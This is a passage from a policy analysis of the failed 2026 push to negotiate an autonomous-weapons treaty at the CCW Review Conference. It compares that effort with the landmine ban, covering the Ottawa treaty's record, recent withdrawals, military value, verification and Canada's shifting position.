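Panama mentioned another possibility, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. A few opponents could not prevent the talks from starting, but they might still prevent the conference from adopting anything, because the article requires the "full participation" of the states represented there.

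### The autumn of 2026

Supporters of a treaty first tried again inside the CCW. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. All except Panama had belonged to the core group for at least one of the three earlier treaties. These governments are the most likely to lead an independent process, yet they chose to work through the CCW again. On 22 October, a coalition of 50 states also called for a strict negotiating mandate.

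The next day Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee at the Review Conference, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, then held a vote on 29 October. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries supported a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and nine countries abstained.

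That was 40 more votes than the nuclear ban conference had needed in 2016. But the resolution asked for talks within the CCW and did not specify a binding instrument, so a country could support it and still oppose a standalone treaty. Opponents of negotiation were isolated, but the vote does not show how many states would join a core group in negotiating outside the CCW.

Even Human Rights Watch was still pressing the CCW parties to act four years after it called for an alternative. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), it warned that failure at the Review Conference would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

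Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November. Løvold reported that a clear majority supported Schialer's plan for a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening its main provisions were in square brackets. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol" and then accepted a mix of binding and non-binding elements.

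At about two in the morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised any negotiations. By half past three, both terms were gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the conference ended shortly before five.

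Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of its account of the closed meeting are second-hand. Other reports support its main points. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, attributes the collapse to Russian objections. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) had reported the obstruction on the Friday. The Swiss news report that Ziegler reproduces names the United States among the opponents of a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules. The evidence that Russia objected to particular words is stronger than the evidence that the United States did.

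The experts now have until 2028 to draft a document of rules. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the parties left the experts to recommend whether the document should be legally binding. The experts also work by consensus, so one state could block that recommendation. Even if the experts agreed on it, a later meeting of the parties could reject it.

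Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed it but acknowledged it was a "glass half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The wording has advanced a little with each mandate, from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026, but the parties never promised that the result would be legally binding. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* argued after the 2023 decision that anything less than a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument was not meaningful progress. That seems too harsh, because the experts later agreed on a description of the weapons and on the need for human control. But Human Rights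 Watch predicted in 2022 that the CCW would produce a voluntary commitment at best, and nothing the parties have adopted since contradicts that prediction.

### What a vote would have changed

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published its own count, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A two-thirds majority of the CCW's 128 parties would be 86. If all 98 states were parties and voted for a binding protocol, they would have 77 per cent of the votes and pass that threshold by 12. Under the consensus rule, however, a single party's objection would block the proposal even if the other 127 supported it.

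The count measures stated positions, and a state that supports a binding instrument in general may dislike a particular draft. Some of the 98 may also have attended as observers, without a vote. If 13 of them were observers or changed their minds, 85 would remain, one short of the two-thirds threshold of 86. But treaty conferences usually require two-thirds of the states present and voting, so abstentions and absences would lower the threshold.

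Other counts give quite different totals because they measure different things. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's monitoring project, Automated Decision Research, counts states that accept the experts' text as a basis for negotiations. The project also lists 130 countries as supporters of a new treaty, including some that are not CCW parties.

Any CCW party could block a change to a two-thirds rule by objecting to it. In an independent process, the organisers would choose the rule. Under a two-thirds rule, the number of votes needed would depend on how many states joined, and would be 66 if only the 98 did. Those 98 states could almost certainly adopt a treaty, but it would bind only the states that ratified it.

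### Since the conference

Løvold concluded that states serious about legal rules would now have to pursue them elsewhere. A reader agreed in a comment below the article, writing that there were still paths to a treaty but that "they do not lead through the CCW". The comment appears under the name Paul Hannon, which is also the name of Mines Action Canada's former director. It goes further than anything the organisation has told the CCW parties, but even if the former director wrote it, he no longer speaks for the organisation.

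Some governments had signalled limited patience before the conference. Belgium warned in October that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would seriously weaken confidence in the CCW. Panama said in September that the experts should meet for no more than five days if they were given another discussion-only mandate.

Canada in 1996 and Norway in 2006 each announced plans for talks outside the CCW as a CCW Review Conference was closing. No government appears to have made a similar announcement on 21 November 2026 or in the two weeks that followed.

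## Whether the landmine model suits autonomous weapons

A government that announced independent talks now would be planning a treaty without Russia and probably without the United States. The landmine treaty has operated without either for 27 years, so its record shows what a ban can achieve when major powers do not join. But armies have more use for autonomy than they had for mines, and an autonomous weapon is harder to recognise.

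### What the landmine treaty has achieved

The treaty has 162 parties, about four-fifths of the world's states. Landmines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), the clearance charity MAG's summary of Landmine Monitor, the landmine campaign's annual report. That was 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. Hunt's *Defiant not Naïve* (2026) compares 6,279 casualties in 2024 with more than 20,000 a year in the early 1990s.

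The Monitor's own records make the treaty look less successful. They begin only in 1999, so the figure for the early 1990s must come from elsewhere. By the end of 2024 they listed 165,724 casualties, according to Common Dreams, which is about 6,400 a year. Mines and ordnance therefore caused more casualties in 2025 than in an average year since the treaty took effect. But the totals include victims of anti-vehicle mines and unexploded shells, which the treaty does not ban, and researchers may now find cases they would once have missed.

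Casualties also depend heavily on wars and their aftermath. Myanmar had 1,891 casualties in 2025 and Syria 1,602, according to Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Together the two countries, neither of which has joined the treaty, had just over half the world total. Syria's casualties rose by more than 50 per cent, and that rise was equal to at least four-fifths of the global increase. Yeshua Moser-Puangsuwan, who co-wrote the Monitor, attributed it to people returning home after the fall of the Assad government. The European states that are withdrawing from the treaty gave notice only in 2025, yet Cyprus Mail's *Landmine casualties hit four year high as states exit ban treaty* (2025) listed their withdrawals among the causes of the 2024 total.

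Clearance and stockpile destruction are better evidence, because the treaty requires both. More than half of the affected parties reduced their known contamination in 2024, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) reports that deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, although the Monitor found that the area cleared had fallen. Some of this work would probably have happened without a treaty. The states that joined were also, on the whole, those that least expected to need mines, so it is hard to separate the treaty's influence from their existing preferences.

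Hunt believes that the ban has also influenced states outside the treaty. She writes that almost all of them have abided by it, and that only "pariah states and non-state armed groups" now use the weapon. But Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025) names Myanmar and Russia as extensive users. Although Russia halted production in 1998, it has mined huge areas of Ukraine since 2022.

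Some Canadian scholars had doubted from the start that stigma would be enough. In 1998 David Lenarcic, in *Knight-Errant?*, and Fen Osler Hampson and Dean Oliver, in *Pulpit Diplomacy*, criticised Canada's approach for relying on moral pressure. Russia's conduct supports their doubts, but the restraint of most other non-parties counts against them, unless those states had no war in which they wanted mines.

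### The withdrawals

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five border Russia and cited its invasion of Ukraine.

Ukraine notified the UN on 8 July 2025 that it would "suspend" its obligations under the treaty, which does not let a party leave during a war. Hunt thinks the suspension was an attempt to avoid that rule, and the Monitor called it unlawful. The Monitor also found signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025, some of it apparently by drone, according to UN News (2025). Military analysts cited in The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025) thought leaving the treaty could help Ukraine slow Russian advances.

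At their annual meeting, the parties affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension. Canada agreed that the obligations bind "at all times and under all circumstances", but called Russia the principal cause of the damage to disarmament treaties (Government of Canada's *22 MSP Ottawa Convention Canada Intervention*). Mines Action Canada was in an awkward position because it had spent three years asking Ottawa to pay for demining in Ukraine, and now the Ukrainian army might lay mines again on land Canadian taxpayers had paid to clear.

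Hunt accepts that the five governments have good reason to fear Russia, but argues that mines will not protect them. The Estonian and Latvian armed forces said publicly in 2024 that they did not need anti-personnel mines, and extensive minefields in Nagorno-Karabakh did not stop Azerbaijan from retaking it. She concluded from conversations with the governments that leaving was "a public relations decision".

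Tollefsen and Evans, who head two ICRC units, make a similar military case on the organisation's blog. Guided weapons, sensors and drones can now close off ground more flexibly than a minefield, and armies can breach minefields faster than before. Self-destructing mines fail too often for a commander to know which ones are still live. They also cite Russian and Norwegian analyses of the first 1,000 days of the war in Ukraine, which contained no significant evidence that anti-personnel mines had given either side a measurable advantage. But they add that reports on the war rarely distinguish anti-personnel from anti-vehicle mines, so those analyses could have missed an advantage.

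If Hunt is right, five governments left the landmine treaty to regain a weapon of little use, because a neighbour outside the treaty had frightened their voters. They would have a stronger reason to leave a treaty that denied them a useful weapon. Still, the other 161 parties stayed, including Norway, which also borders Russia. Lebanon has since joined.

### Military value

Governments could give up mines without losing much militarily, as the 1996 Red Cross study had argued. That argument isn't plausible for autonomous weapons now. Tollefsen and Evans consider mines obsolete largely because drones and networked sensors do the same work better, and they cite an estimate that drones cause 80 per cent of troop casualties. Their defence of the landmine ban therefore depends on the value of technologies that engineers would use to build autonomous weapons.

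The estimate covers all drones, including those that people steer, so it does not measure the value of letting software choose the target. But that value is unlikely to be small. Armies want AI to help them find and strike targets faster and more accurately, according to AFP's *'Killer robots' talks in battle against the clock* (2026), and a drone that can finish its attack after the enemy jams its radio has an obvious advantage. The American government is also less receptive to moral pressure than it was in 1997. Volpi Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, promising "maximum lethality, not tepid legality".

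J. Marshall Beier and Ann Denholm Crosby argued in *Harnessing Change for Continuity* (1998) that the landmine treaty left military practice intact. They meant this as a criticism, but it also helps explain why so many armies accepted the treaty. Rules that changed how armies find and attack their enemies would be a much larger demand.

Campaigners can reply that they want armies to give up only weapons that target people or that nobody can properly control, not all drones or AI. Stop Killer Robots points out that some of the states behind a 2025 paper supporting negotiations have declared a military interest in autonomous weapons. Their reply is a good one for a gun that shoots down missiles, but it is less convincing for a drone that hunts infantry, which a small army facing a large one might want most.

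### Victims nobody can identify

The landmine campaign could introduce diplomats to people who had lost their legs, but campaigners against autonomous weapons have no comparable group of survivors. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use of the weapons, according to the Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), and their leaders warned that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people. But the legal scholar Craig Martin writes in *Policy Brief on Canada's Position on Autonomous Weapons* that AI targeting and autonomous weapons with very little human supervision have "arguably already been deployed" in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran.

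Even a survivor of an attack by an autonomous weapon might not know that a program chose the target. A mine injury shows what kind of weapon caused it, but after a drone strike, the wounds and wreckage may look the same whether a person or a program chose the target. The army that launched the drone holds the records that could show which it was.

Mines Action Canada responds that states should act before there are victims, as they did with blinding lasers. This is a sound reason to legislate early, but it does not replace the public pressure that landmine survivors helped create. The letters the Canadian foreign ministry received in 1995 were about injuries that had already happened.

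### Defining and detecting the weapon

An autonomous weapon is harder to define than a mine because autonomy depends on how a weapon operates, and a software update can remove a drone's need for an operator's approval.

Campaigners could answer this objection better than they usually do by citing the landmine treaty, which also defines the weapon by what it does. It bans mines that the victim sets off, so it covers "smart" mines that are supposed to switch themselves off, and an improvised bomb can count as a mine if a person's step triggers it. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise prohibit any weapon that attacks people without a human decision, whatever its components. An anti-personnel mine nearly fits that description, since nobody decides to detonate it when the victim arrives.

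Drafters would still face difficult cases. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, whether by design or only in practice. A weapon that targets trucks will kill their drivers. States would have to decide whether that counts as targeting people, and many armies would refuse a treaty that said it did.

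Detecting violations would be harder still. A state can destroy its mines in front of witnesses and would need a factory to replace them, but it could disable a drone's ability to choose targets and restore it overnight. Campaigners can fairly answer that the landmine treaty has no routine inspections either. It relies on each party's reports and on the Monitor, which was willing to report signs of mine use by Ukraine despite wide international sympathy for the country. But the Monitor's researchers look for a weapon that stays in the ground. To check on autonomous weapons, they would need armies' strike records, which a treaty would have to require armies to keep and disclose.

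Mines have no civilian use, but drones, cameras and recognition software have many, so the parts of an autonomous weapon would remain on sale under a ban. Tollefsen and Evans put the price of a commercial surveillance system at about $2,000. Most states no longer manufacture mines, but the growing use of improvised mines is adding to contamination. A ban on autonomous weapons could similarly keep finished products off the market without stopping armed groups from assembling their own. It would still be worthwhile, since improvised weapons are usually harder to produce in large numbers.

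### Canada's changing position

The landmine talks also needed a government to call them. In November 2019, Canada told the CCW parties that the convention was "the appropriate forum" for discussing autonomous weapons (Government of Canada, 2019). A month later, Prime Minister Trudeau instructed his new foreign minister to advance international efforts to ban fully autonomous weapons. The research group Project Ploughshares welcomed the instruction in *In a welcome shift, Canada makes banning killer robots a foreign policy* (2020). But its *How Canada can get up to speed on the ban* warned that the defence department would have to support the policy fully. Existing defence policy promised only "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force and did not make clear what was appropriate.

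The government never carried out the instruction, according to Project Ploughshares' *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons*. In March 2022, Canada backed the American-led proposal for voluntary principles. It did not join the 23 countries, including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, that called for limits on certain types of weapon.

In a 2024 submission to the UN, *Canada's views on Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Canadian government opposed fully autonomous weapons, partly because they would make responsibility for decisions hard to trace. But it thought that weapons without human control would already break the laws of war, so it was "unclear at this stage what gaps" a treaty would fill. It also asked states to agree on how much human involvement those laws require, and if they have not agreed on that, a treaty would have at least one gap to fill.

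In October 2025, Global Affairs Canada (2025) expressed concern about "procedural blockages" in the CCW, but Canada still did not ask for a treaty. The following month, a working paper from the Government of Canada (2025) supported meaningful human control "where it is required" to uphold the laws of war, which lets each army decide when it is required. In early 2026, the defence department invited delegates to a briefing with SIPRI (2026), a Swedish research institute, on how states speeding up their adoption of military AI can buy it responsibly.

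Martin called Canada's position "studied ambiguity". He noted that Canada had contributed papers on algorithmic bias and on legal regulation, and that the draft text in Geneva closely matched Canada's stated views. Automated Decision Research ranked Canada among the more active speakers at the experts' meeting in March 2026. Martin wanted Canada to use that expertise to help lead negotiations on the text, but within the CCW, so he was not proposing a second Ottawa Process. He saw few other forums that could act quickly.

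Canada's stance in November 2026 is harder to establish. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) lists the seven states that proposed negotiations before the Review Conference, and Canada is not among them. It was also not one of the five states that had voted against the General Assembly committee's resolution in October. Neither fact shows whether it would have accepted a binding protocol.

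Most of the conditions that led to Axworthy's invitation no longer hold. Autonomous weapons are more useful than mines were, the public is less vocal, and Canada's closest ally opposes binding rules. A determined foreign minister could still act as Axworthy did, but with more risk and less support.

### Other possible sponsors

Austria is the most obvious alternative. It drafted the first text of the landmine treaty, hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, and made more interventions than any country except Russia at the experts' meeting in March 2026. Brazil has been better at organising other states. It delivered a joint statement for 42 countries in September 2025 and an updated one for 47 a year later, but both called for negotiations "within the CCW".

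A sponsor would not need many more supporters to begin talks outside the CCW. The landmine and cluster munition processes each started with about 50 states. By September 2026, 76 states had accepted the experts' text as a basis for negotiations, and the African members of the CCW had supported it as a group. But South Africa's warning against moving the talks elsewhere suggests that African governments might not follow a sponsor out of the CCW.

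The seven states that proposed negotiations in 2026 also have fewer ties to the armies that a treaty would need to influence. Belgium is the only NATO member among them, whereas the landmine core group of ten included Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands and Norway. Those four could show their allies that a country could give up mines and stay in NATO. Austria could host a conference and write a good draft, but it couldn't offer the same reassurance about autonomous weapons unless some NATO governments joined.
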